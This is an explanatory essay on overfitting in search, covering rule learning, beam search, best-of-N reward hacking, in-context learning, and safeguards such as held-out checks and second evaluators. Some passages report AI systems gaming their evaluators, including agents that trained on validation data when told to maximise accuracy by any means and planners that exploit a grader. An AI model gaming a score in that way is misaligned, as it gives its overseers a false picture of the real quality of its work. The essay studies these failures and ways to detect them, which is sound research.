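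Quinlan and Cameron-Jones suspected that any training set contains "fluke theories", which fit the data well but predict poorly (cited in Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna, 2016, *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning*). A wider search is more likely to find them. For example, if half of all customers default, a meaningless rule that covers ten customers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten. A program that tries ten such rules will probably not find a perfect one, but a program that tries 10,000 will find about ten. A useful rule that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being right about all ten customers, so a wide search will often choose a fluke over it.

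This is the optimiser's curse with rules as the options. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* argues that the share of cases a rule gets right can be an unbiased estimate of its quality and still overestimate the quality of the rule the search selects.

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed layered search, which starts with a very narrow search and widens it step by step. It stops when two successive steps fail to find a better rule. The resulting rules were often more accurate than those from either the narrowest search or a moderately wide one.

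Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) later repeated the comparison with several scoring formulas. Wider searches improved accuracy with some formulas and reduced it with others. Formulas that worked well in a narrow search usually didn't benefit from a wide one. Janssen and Fürnkranz recommended using one score to decide which rules to develop further and another to judge finished rules, the same separation that A* makes between exploring and choosing.

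Harris and colleagues tested whether a program could find the right amount of search. For each of 1,000 artificial datasets, the program tried several search widths and kept the one that worked best on held-back data. Adjusting the width alone hardly helped. The resulting rules were more precise than those from a standard width on 419 datasets and less precise on 403. Results improved when the program also adjusted how strongly the score favoured rules that cover many examples, doing better on 511 datasets and worse on 416. It then chose wide searches more often, presumably because rules that fit by chance usually cover few examples and the adjusted score could guard against them.

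### Wider searches in translation

In machine translation, the language model can itself be the evaluator. The model gives every possible translation a probability, and a program called beam search looks for one with a high probability. The program builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is the beam size. With k = 1, it takes the most probable token each time.

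Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode...*, trained four translation models and measured how closely their output matched human translations. The match was closest at a beam size of 4 and became much worse with larger beams, even though these found translations to which the models assigned higher probability.

Translation models often assign the highest probability to an empty translation. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne in which an exact search for the most probable translation returned an empty text in more than half of cases. Larger models do this less often, but still in a considerable share of cases.

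An empty text can score highest because every added token lowers the probability of the whole text. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, its total probability is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty text scores higher. A narrow beam drops the empty text at the first step, because 0.001 is far too low to make the shortlist. A beam wide enough to keep the empty text will eventually return it.

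Meister and colleagues show that beam search is equivalent to an exact search that favors high-probability text but penalizes any step much less probable than the best available one. Stopping before the first word would incur a large penalty. When they added such penalties to the score explicitly, exact search produced translations about as good as those from beam search, so the narrow beam had been compensating for a fault in the score as well as saving computation.

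The same problem doesn't arise in grammar correction. Stahlberg and colleagues trained a model of the same design to correct mistakes in sentences, and its performance levelled off at a beam size of about 10 without falling. They attribute the difference to ambiguity. A sentence may have hundreds of good translations, which split the probability, but it usually has only a few good corrections. On average, their model gave its top correction 40% of the total probability, which makes it hard for a bad answer to score higher.

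In grammar correction, widening the beam beyond 10 also made no difference, because the program already found the most probable correction every time. Its score could rise no further, so this result doesn't show that a search can keep improving its score without harm. In translation, even a beam size of 500 missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair.

Image captioning shows a milder version of the effect. In *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, Borgeaud and Emerson (2019) measured captions by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human-written captions. The score rose from 25.4 with a beam size of 1 to 27.2 with 10, then fell to 26.3 with 100. They report that Vinyals and colleagues had earlier called this decline overfitting and recommended small beams to guard against it.

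Borgeaud and Emerson offer another explanation, which they compare to vote splitting in an election. Suppose ten similar, informative captions have a probability of 3% each and one bland caption has 5%. The bland caption wins, even though the informative ones total 30%. They changed the scoring so that similar captions supported each other. With one measure of similarity, BLEU was 28.0 with a beam size of 10 and 28.2 with 100, so the wider search no longer did any harm.

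The two explanations are compatible, because vote splitting describes why the score is wrong and overfitting describes what happens when a search relies on a wrong score. But the errors here are systematic rather than random. A translation model that overrates empty texts will do so every time, so scoring the same text again would not reveal the mistake.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Chatbot developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and use it as the evaluator. In best-of-N selection, a program draws N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as N grows, the true quality of the selected answer first improves, then declines. Researchers usually call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

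Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account. They rank all possible answers by reward and describe each by its percentile u, from 0 to 1. The best of N then has the density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. The expected true value depends on how good the answers are at the very top of the ranking. Their theorem states that, as N grows, this value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four patterns:

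- it rises throughout
- it rises and then falls, which is reward hacking
- it falls and then rises
- it falls throughout

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a decline is inevitable only if the highest-scoring answers are bad enough. The noisy evaluator described earlier follows the first pattern, and the buggy one follows the second.

The theorem also seems to need a condition that its statement leaves out. Suppose answers are ranked by reward, and those in the bottom half are worth 1, the next 40% are worth 0, the next 9.9% are worth 1 and the top 0.1% are worth 0. The expected true value is then 0.60 for one answer, 0.39 for the best of three, 0.90 for the best of 100 and almost 0 for the best of 10,000, so it falls, rises and then falls again. It would change direction at most once if the true value itself did so as the reward rises. That condition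 plausibly describes a reward model that is reliable up to a point, but it may not hold, so someone who sees quality start to fall can't be sure it will never recover.

The remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose is hedging, which means relying less on the highest score. One method, soft best-of-N, draws the answer at random, giving answer i a probability proportional to

exp(λ × reward of answer i).

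For three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. With λ = 0 they would be equal, and with a very large λ the program would always choose the third. Another method varies the number of answers at random around a chosen average. The HedgeTune algorithm then finds the setting with the highest expected true value. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, for instance from a better but more expensive evaluator, so hedging can't correct a reward model when there is nothing better to check it against.

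In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, well-tuned soft selection gave a true value about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of an established one, which served as the standard, and used these to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell, hedging kept it at its peak. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with the standard from the start, the best setting was to ignore the reward. Other remedies lower a score when the evaluator's estimate is uncertain.

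Best-of-N selection can also fail when the candidates are physical actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Every few steps, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for progress and safety, and the arm carries out the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately made this simulator inaccurate, either by misplacing objects by about 10 cm or by making the arm too responsive or not responsive enough. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator to compare the original scores with the true values.

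| Setting | Candidates (N) | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, all types of error | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Handing over a soda, objects misplaced | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm not responsive enough | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |

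Overall, more candidates helped, but only about half as much as with an accurate simulator, which raised safe completion to 49.8%. The researchers chose the other rows because they show the problem clearly, and the soda and banana results come from only ten attempts at each setting. These rows show that search can make results worse on particular tasks even when it helps on average.

The divergence is clearest in a task with a frying pan. As N rose from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, but it always did when its movements were chosen using the accurate simulator.

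Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that accepted only movements the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. In the same saved situations, the number of unsafe choices under this rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Each unsafe choice was a movement that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe.

Soft selection reduced the effect of errors in the arm's responsiveness. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for an arm that was not responsive enough and from 47.8% to 52.2% for one that was too responsive. With misplaced objects, it raised safe completion by only about one percentage point. The best value of λ differed between the three types of error, so a developer would need to know something about the errors to choose it.

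### The signature of overfitting

These cases suggest that any search is overfitting if, as N grows, the score of the chosen candidate keeps rising while its true value stalls or falls. Checking for this requires varying N, recording the score the search uses, and measuring true value separately.

A gap between score and true value doesn't alone show that more search is harmful, because the gap also grows in the noisy example, where more search helps. A levelling-off in true value isn't enough either, because if the score levels off too, as it probably does in grammar correction, the search may have run out of better candidates.

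All the language-model and robot cases concern searches that an outside program runs around a model. They don't show that a similar search takes place within a forward pass or a chain of thought, but they do indicate what such a search should look like if it exists. The following predictions are inferences from the three views, not claims that their supporters have made:

| View | As the model does more computation on one problem | Typical mistakes |
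|---|---|---|
| The model searches | Its internal score for the chosen answer rises, and true value stalls or falls wherever its evaluator has large errors | Answers of a kind that its evaluator overrates, more often as it considers more of them |
| The model applies heuristics | No consistent divergence, because it isn't selecting from a growing set | Wrong answers where a stored rule doesn't fit, whatever the number of alternatives |
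| No simple algorithm describes the model | Divergence on some tasks and not on others | No single pattern across tasks |

A test would have to change how many candidates the model examines without changing the question. Adding options to a multiple-choice question would not be enough, because even a model that ranked all the options in one calculation would be more likely to pick an overrated option from a longer list. This effect, the optimiser's curse, applies to any choice of the highest noisy score, whether or not the model examined each option individually.

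A model could also inherit overfitting without searching. Leela's policy learned from the results of tree searches, and some language models learn from answers that a reward model selected. If those searches favoured overrated answers, a network trained on the results could reproduce those mistakes by applying stored rules. A model's preference for overrated answers is therefore weak evidence of search. Better evidence would be a preference that grows with search effort during use.

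The third view makes the weakest prediction, because almost any mixture of results would fit it. It would be in doubt only if the same internal components caused the same divergence across many unrelated tasks.

In the studies so far, giving a model more time improved its results. The Sokoban network made better plans when it had to wait before moving, and GPT-OSS-120B won more games of four-in-a-row at higher reasoning effort. Neither result is evidence against overfitting, because a search that later overfits also finds truly better choices at first. To test for overfitting, researchers would need to extend the computation much further and track both the model's own score for its choice and the choice's actual quality.

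## Fitting a rule to examples in the prompt

Overfitting is hard to test for because researchers usually can't see how highly a model scores its own answer. Using examples in a prompt avoids much of this problem. If a model learns in context by searching for a rule that fits the examples, its score for a rule is how well the rule fits them. Researchers who generate the examples also know the true rule and how much noise they added, so a model that fits the examples too closely should make recognisable mistakes on the next example.

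### Least squares and ridge regression

In linear regression, the rule multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results. For an input (a, b), the output is y = w₁a + w₂b, and the task is to find w₁ and w₂ from examples. Suppose both true weights are 1. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.8) should give 2 and 1.8, but noise raises the first output to 2.2 and lowers the second to 1.6.

Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With two weights and two examples, it can reduce the error to zero by solving w₁ + w₂ = 2.2 and w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.6. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

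squared error on the examples + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on the examples | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Least squares | −0.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 1.13 |

Least squares has overfitted. It matches both examples perfectly, but its prediction for a new input is three times too high. The two inputs are nearly identical, so only the small difference between them shows the effects of the two weights separately, and the noise is larger than that difference.

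The best penalty depends on the noise. If the true weights and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances τ² and σ² respectively, ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the smallest expected squared error on new inputs. A Bayesian with the correct prior would make the same predictions.

With more weights, least squares does worst when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. The table shows the expected error for 20 weights when the inputs, weights and noise all have a variance of 1. The figures come from standard formulas, and those for ridge regression are approximate. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

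| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 20 | no finite average | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and least squares conventionally picks the smallest. With exactly 20, only one set fits, even if its weights are extreme. With many more, no set can match all the noise, which tends to cancel out. As examples are added, the error therefore falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Well-tuned ridge regression has no peak, so a peak is a useful sign that a learner is fitting noise.

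### Transformers trained on regression problems

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on such problems. Each prompt listed inputs of 20 numbers with their outputs, using new random weights. On the same scale as above, the model's error on prompts without noise was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have done this by recalling a set of weights from training, because even the best of the 32 million sets it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2.

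Garg and colleagues then added noise to the outputs, which had been noiseless in training. The model's error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples. Like least squares, the model showed double descent: over part of the range, extra examples made its predictions worse. Ridge regression would have been the better method, but as Garg and colleagues point out, a model trained on noiseless data can't be expected to learn it.

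Transformers trained on noisy data make predictions similar to those of ridge regression. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on problems with eight weights, varying the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the true weights. They then compared the transformers' predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties. For every combination of σ² and τ², the closest match was ridge regression with the best possible penalty, σ²/τ². However, the comparison covers only prompts with fewer examples than weights, so it doesn't directly show that the peak at eight examples disappears.

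A small model may also give a ridge-like answer, and so avoid fitting noise, because it can't compute a closer fit. When Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on data without noise, those with at least eight layers matched least squares, while those with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression.

Later theoretical work is consistent with these findings. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can perform ridge regression on the examples in a prompt to any desired precision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, concludes that the training distribution shapes which algorithm a model learns to apply in context, which fits the difference between the two experiments.

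### Gradient descent in a forward pass

A transformer could fit the weights by gradient descent. Starting with every weight at zero, one step of gradient descent gives the following prediction for a new input x:

η × [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …].

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, η is the step size, and xᵢ·x is the dot product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. Attention does a similar calculation, because it weights each earlier position by how well it matches the current one.

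Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that the two calculations can be identical in linear attention, a simplified version that leaves out one normalisation step. They also trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems. It learned the weights from the proof, apart from a difference in scale, and its errors on inputs larger than any in training grew as gradient descent's did. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

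These experiments used data without noise, but the two-weight problem shows what noise would do. With η = 0.3, gradient descent gives:

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on the examples | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | −0.73 | 2.93 | 0.0001 | 2.93 |

After the first few steps, the fit to the examples keeps improving while the prediction gets worse. This is the pattern overfitting produces, with more steps taking the place of more candidates. A transformer that took one plain step per layer would run out of layers long before step 1,000, so its limited depth would protect it from overfitting. Deep transformers learn faster methods, which weaken this protection.

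In a second paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task closer to language modelling. The models predicted the next item in synthetic sequences, such as the successive states of a simple physical system. As the context grew, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of an improved gradient method.

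The researchers then gave these transformers regression problems in which inputs and outputs alternated. The models learned from the examples, but they had been trained to predict each item from the one before it, so they paired each input with its output and also each output with the unrelated input that followed. The false pairs made the error rise before it fell. Least squares showed the same rise when the researchers fitted it to the same pairs, which is good evidence that the transformers were fitting a rule to pairs of neighbouring items.

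Both papers call this process mesa-optimisation, but neither least squares nor gradient descent has to compare candidate rules. Least squares can calculate its weights directly from a formula, and gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. Overfitting to the examples in a prompt is therefore evidence that a model fitted a rule to them, but not that it found the rule by searching.

### Rule-finding in pretrained language models

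The transformers in these experiments were trained only on synthetic problems, whereas language models learn from text and may handle examples differently. An unfinished blog post, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with standard regression methods on data from a non-linear formula. It reports that the model beat all of them on about half the samples. But it describes the model's performance on the other half both as similar to a simple nearest-neighbour method and as clearly worse than traditional methods, so this is weak evidence. The data also appear to contain no noise to overfit.

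Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, ran a more systematic test using randomly generated automata with three states. Each automaton reads a string of the letters a, b and c, moves between states according to fixed rules, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on the state it reaches. For example, an automaton can count a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and output 1 whenever the running total is divisible by three.

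In the transducer task, the prompt contained 30 letters and the automaton's output after each of the first 29, and the model had to predict the last output. In the completion task, the prompt contained 30 strings that an automaton accepted, meaning that its final output for each was 1, and the model had to complete a new string so that the automaton would accept it too.

The researchers compared the models with two kinds of program. An n-gram program looks for earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 symbols and predicts what usually came next. The brute-force program is an explicit search. It tries every three-state automaton, keeps those consistent with the examples and takes a vote among them.

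| Method | Completion task | Transducer task |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| 2-gram | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Best language model on each task | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Random string, or always the same output | 53.3% | 68.9% |

The best models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the completion task and Qwen2.5-7B on the transducer task. Every model did worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks, even though a transformer can represent an n-gram rule. The researchers cite earlier work in which transformers trained specifically on automata learned new ones better than n-gram programs did. The weakness therefore seems to come from how language models are trained, which fits the view that training data shape the algorithm a model uses.

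These results apply when the prompt doesn't explain what produced the strings. When the researchers told GPT-5 that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs and asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy on the transducer task rose to 96.7%, about the same as brute force. GPT-5 could have deduced the rules from the outputs, so this doesn't show that it tried out different automata. The same information didn't help on the completion task, but GPT-5 reached 87.5% when the researchers presented the automaton as a puzzle about rooms with coloured walls.

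Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning on this puzzle looks more like a collection of heuristics. Gupta and colleagues examined 60 of the model's attempts at the automaton that checks divisibility by three. They found mostly local rules, such as "the letter a leaves the output unchanged", and the model never recognised the running total. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

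The study tests whether models can find a rule, but not whether they overfit, because all 29 example outputs are correct. Flipping a few of them would make it a test of overfitting. Researchers could then check whether a model's mistakes match automata that fit the flipped outputs, and whether these mistakes become more common as the model reasons for longer.

### Each new token as a test

There is a reason to expect that next-token training discourages this kind of overfitting. In the regression experiments, Garg and colleagues trained their transformer to minimise the average, over every position in the prompt, of

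loss(prediction from the first i examples, output of example i + 1).

The model has to predict each output before it can read it, so any rule it infers from the first i examples is tested on the next one. Matching the earlier examples doesn't in itself lower the training loss. Suppose the third example in the two-weight problem is (0, 1), with a noisy output of 1.1. Least squares predicts 3, with a squared error of 3.61, whereas ridge regression predicts 1.13, with an error of about 0.001. Over millions of noisy prompts, training should favour the procedure and penalty strength that better predict the next example. Akyürek and colleagues' results fit this explanation.

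Language models also learn by predicting each token from the ones before it so, by the same argument, their training should penalise in-context overfitting. The regression experiments don't establish this for language models.

The argument is also limited because training reduces the average error on the kinds of prompt it contains. Garg and colleagues' model overfitted when its prompts contained noise, and a language model could likewise overfit to a list of mislabelled examples if such lists are rare in its training text. Text also often repeats itself, so training rewards a model for copying earlier passages exactly, including their mistakes.

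A model reasoning in a chain of thought may propose a rule, check it against the examples in the prompt and revise it until it fits. Those examples are then no longer an independent test of the rule, because the model used them to find it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would still penalise rules that fail on a new case, but it tests the model only once per answer, while next-token training tests it at every position.

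Resistance to noise doesn't rule out search either. A model could compare several rules using a score that penalises complicated ones, much as ridge regression penalises large weights. It would then overfit less than a model that scored rules only by how well they fit the examples.

A parallel argument applies to the weights. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) considers training for a single epoch, which uses each data point only once. Every batch is then new to the current weights, so the loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen data, and reducing the training loss also reduces the loss on unseen data on average. If training repeats the data, the weights already depend on the examples, and the model can lower its loss by becoming certain of outputs it has seen before. Aitchison therefore doesn't expect single-epoch training to increase overfitting,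 and argues that this is why language models overfit little after training on very large datasets.

Even if a model's weights are protected from overfitting, the model can still overfit the examples in a prompt. Garg and colleagues generated new prompts for every training step, so their main model met Aitchison's condition, but it still fitted the noise in its prompt's examples.

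## Detecting and rejecting overfitted answers

A model that has fitted a rule too closely to the examples in its prompt can still avoid a bad answer if it checks the rule before relying on it. Other searches can use similar safeguards, such as marking down scores that seem unreliable, testing the leading candidates on fresh data, preferring candidates with short descriptions, or consulting a second evaluator. If these safeguards work well, the search may show no overfitting, which makes it hard to distinguish from a system that never searched.

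### Penalising uncertain scores

Particle physicists who look for an unexpected signal at many energies will find apparent signals by chance, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. To correct for it, they demand stronger evidence the more places they look. A proposal on an alignment forum applies the same correction to an AI system that chooses between options.

Suppose the system compares 40 options, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error. About 5% of such errors, or two in 40, are larger than two standard deviations, and an error is as likely to be too low as too high. The system should therefore expect to overrate about one option by at least two standard deviations. To compensate, it subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate before choosing the highest.

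The penalty grows with the number of options. By the same reasoning, it should be about 1.3 standard deviations for 10 options, 3.1 for 1,000 and 4.4 for 200,000. (The proposal uses five for 200,000, which is slightly more than its own reasoning requires.)

The penalty changes the choice only when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the two leading options are A, with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and B, with an estimate of 13 and a standard deviation of 4. If there are 40 options in total, the penalty is about 2 standard deviations, which lowers A to 8 and B to 5, so the system picks A. If there are five, the penalty is 0.84 standard deviations, which lowers A to 9.2 and B to 9.6, so the system picks B.

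If the distribution of true values is known, a system can correct its scores without counting its options. It multiplies each score by the share expected to be real, using the formula given earlier for noisy scores. If true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 25, the expected true values are 9.6 for A and 7.9 for B, so A is better. If the variance is 100, they are 9.9 and 11.2, and B is better. The look-elsewhere penalty is a rough substitute for this correction when the distribution is unknown.

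According to the proposal, its assumptions seldom hold exactly. Errors can have heavy tails, and options that share a mistake aren't independent. Options far behind the leader hardly matter, so the system should count only those close enough to win through an error, then recalculate the penalty.

A more serious limitation is that penalizing uncertainty requires an accurate estimate of how uncertain each score is. The buggy evaluator described earlier gives one candidate in 1,000 a score of 10 with no sign of an error, so the penalty would leave that candidate in first place.

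### Testing candidates on fresh data

Held-out data can reveal errors that the searcher has no reason to suspect. *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025) used it to learn short programs from 200 labelled examples. In one task, each example was a string of ones and zeros, and the label depended on whether ten fixed positions contained an odd number of ones. GPT-5 saw 100 of the examples and proposed a Python program, which the system then tested on the 100 held-out examples. The system usually allowed up to five attempts. It stopped if a program made no mistakes on the held-out examples, and otherwise returned the program that made the fewest.

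For comparison, the researchers trained a transformer with the design of Qwen3-1.7B from scratch on 200 examples. It reached 100% accuracy on its training examples in every task. The table shows accuracy on new inputs of length 100:

| Rule to learn | Trained transformer | Propose and check |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones in ten fixed positions | 50.3% | 100% |
| The input is a palindrome | 49.2% | 100% |
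| The input contains 00111111 | 53.6% | 100% |
| Two kinds of bracket are correctly nested | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| The number is prime (all non-primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9) | 58.8% | 100% |
| Parity of a cryptographic hash of the input | 49.8% | 50.1% |

A smaller transformer, with 76 million parameters, did little better than guessing on the ten-position rule even after training on a larger set of 100,000 examples.

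The held-out test is reliable when there are few candidates. A program that is right 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 checks, so the chance that at least one of five such programs passes is about 3%. With 500 such programs, about three would pass by luck, so a search that tests many candidates can overfit its held-out data too.

The hash task shows that a check is useful only if the system acts on its result. If five programs guess at random, the best will typically get about 56% of the held-out examples right. That score would have been a clear sign that the search had failed, but the procedure returns its best program anyway.

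GPT-5 also tested rules within its own reasoning. In a published example, it looked for the primality rule by first checking final digits, then excluding multiples of small primes, and eventually arrived at a standard primality test. This resembles a search carried out in writing, although GPT-5 must have known the test already. For the ten-position rule, it started with simple guesses and then switched to solving a system of linear equations, which can find the positions without comparing candidates.

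### Preferring short descriptions

Another way to detect overfitting is to check whether a short description of an answer is enough to reproduce its score. Accidental features of the data take many words to specify, whereas a good method often takes only a few.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this on Claude Opus agents doing machine learning research. An "explorer" agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model and received the model's validation score after each attempt. A second agent summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens. A third agent had to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

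If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary can hold about 530 bits. Recording 5,000 yes-or-no labels takes 5,000 bits, so the summary has no room for most of the accidents in a validation set of that size. The paper turns this into a bound. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the reproduced model's validation score and its true accuracy is at most

√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

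where B is the number of tokens in the summary, V is the size of the vocabulary and n is the number of validation examples. For B = 32, V = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 20 percentage points with 5,000 examples and 6 points with 50,000. The bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the summaries consist of familiar technical shorthand.

For 38 of 41 explorer results across eight datasets, the model reproduced from the summary came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each attempt had improved on its best so far. It did as well as explorers that saw exact scores, although it had much less information to overfit to.

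The researchers then deliberately caused overfitting by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. Explorers often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Summaries of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

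This detection rate is very good, but training on the validation set is a crude form of overfitting, and subtler forms may be harder to detect. The method also depends on what the model reading the summary already knows. If that model had memorised the validation set before the experiment, a few words could be enough for it to reproduce the overfitted answer.

### Using a second evaluator

A second evaluator helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both had the same bug, the second would make no difference. Suppose instead that the second catches 90% of the candidates affected by the first one's bug and rejects no good ones. One candidate in 10,000 then gets through with an inflated score, instead of one in 1,000. A search over 1,000 candidates now returns one with an average true value of about 2.9, up from 1.2. With 10,000 candidates, the average is 1.4, and with 100,000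 it is almost zero. The check raises the best search size from about 130 candidates to about 900, but a wide enough search still overfits.

A language model can also evaluate its own answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question. The model then checked each promising answer up to 50 times, rewriting it as a formal proof and looking for mistakes. The program chose the answer that passed the most checks. If the leading answers were nearly tied, the model compared them directly.

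| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best-checked of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was correct, and it passed 98% of its checks. The most common answer, which appeared 124 times, was wrong and passed 36%. Another wrong answer passed 76%, so a slightly worse evaluator could have chosen it.

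Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of samples, even among questions with at least one correct answer in the sample, where more candidates should make it harder for an evaluator to avoid mistakes. They attribute this to larger samples being more likely to include a correct answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. Over this range of sample sizes, the search found better candidates faster than it found misleading ones.

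Self-checking sometimes missed correct answers. For 11 AIME problems, at least one of the 200 answers was correct, but the program chose a correct answer for only eight of them. On a set of olympiad questions, self-checking did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. Repeating a check 50 times averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't help much when the model consistently accepts the same flawed argument.

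The models were much worse at checking answers without the elaborate procedure. On a set of difficult cases, GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length, recognised 69%. A model can therefore solve difficult problems and still often fail to reject a wrong answer. The figures don't show how well current models check ordinary answers, because these models are now old and the cases were left over from the researchers' Gemini experiments.

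### Avoiding plans that exploit the evaluator

A capable agent might avoid producing overrated candidates instead of having to reject them. One argument for this, also from the alignment forums, starts with a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each will produce. If the actor's goal is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a large enough space of plans will contain some.

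An agent that wants diamonds may use a grader to compare a few plans. But if it examined every possible plan and chose the one with the highest grade, it would expect that plan to fool the grader and produce few diamonds, so it would choose another way of planning.

The argument's author reports usually considering at most three plans, and attributes most of the planning to the habits of thought that generate them. An agent whose habits developed by obtaining diamonds would seldom think of plans for deceiving its own grader. The author accepts that it could still make mistakes. For example, a child who values hard work might read about the brain and ask a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration. The author claims only that such an agent doesn't deliberately look for errors in its own judgement.

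One critic replied that both agents choose plans using the output of some predictive model, so both depend on something recognising that a plan exploits the evaluator. A grader could also give low grades to plans that would deceive it. On this view, the two designs differ only in how often they miss such plans, and the argument doesn't establish how often either does. The critic added that considering two or three plans offers no protection in itself, because the process that generated them may already have selected for the wrong thing.

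Another critic objected that an agent still picks the highest-rated plan among those it hasn't excluded. People don't examine every possible plan either, but still invent and join destructive cults and ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society might need to search as widely, with a similar risk of finding ideas that mislead it.

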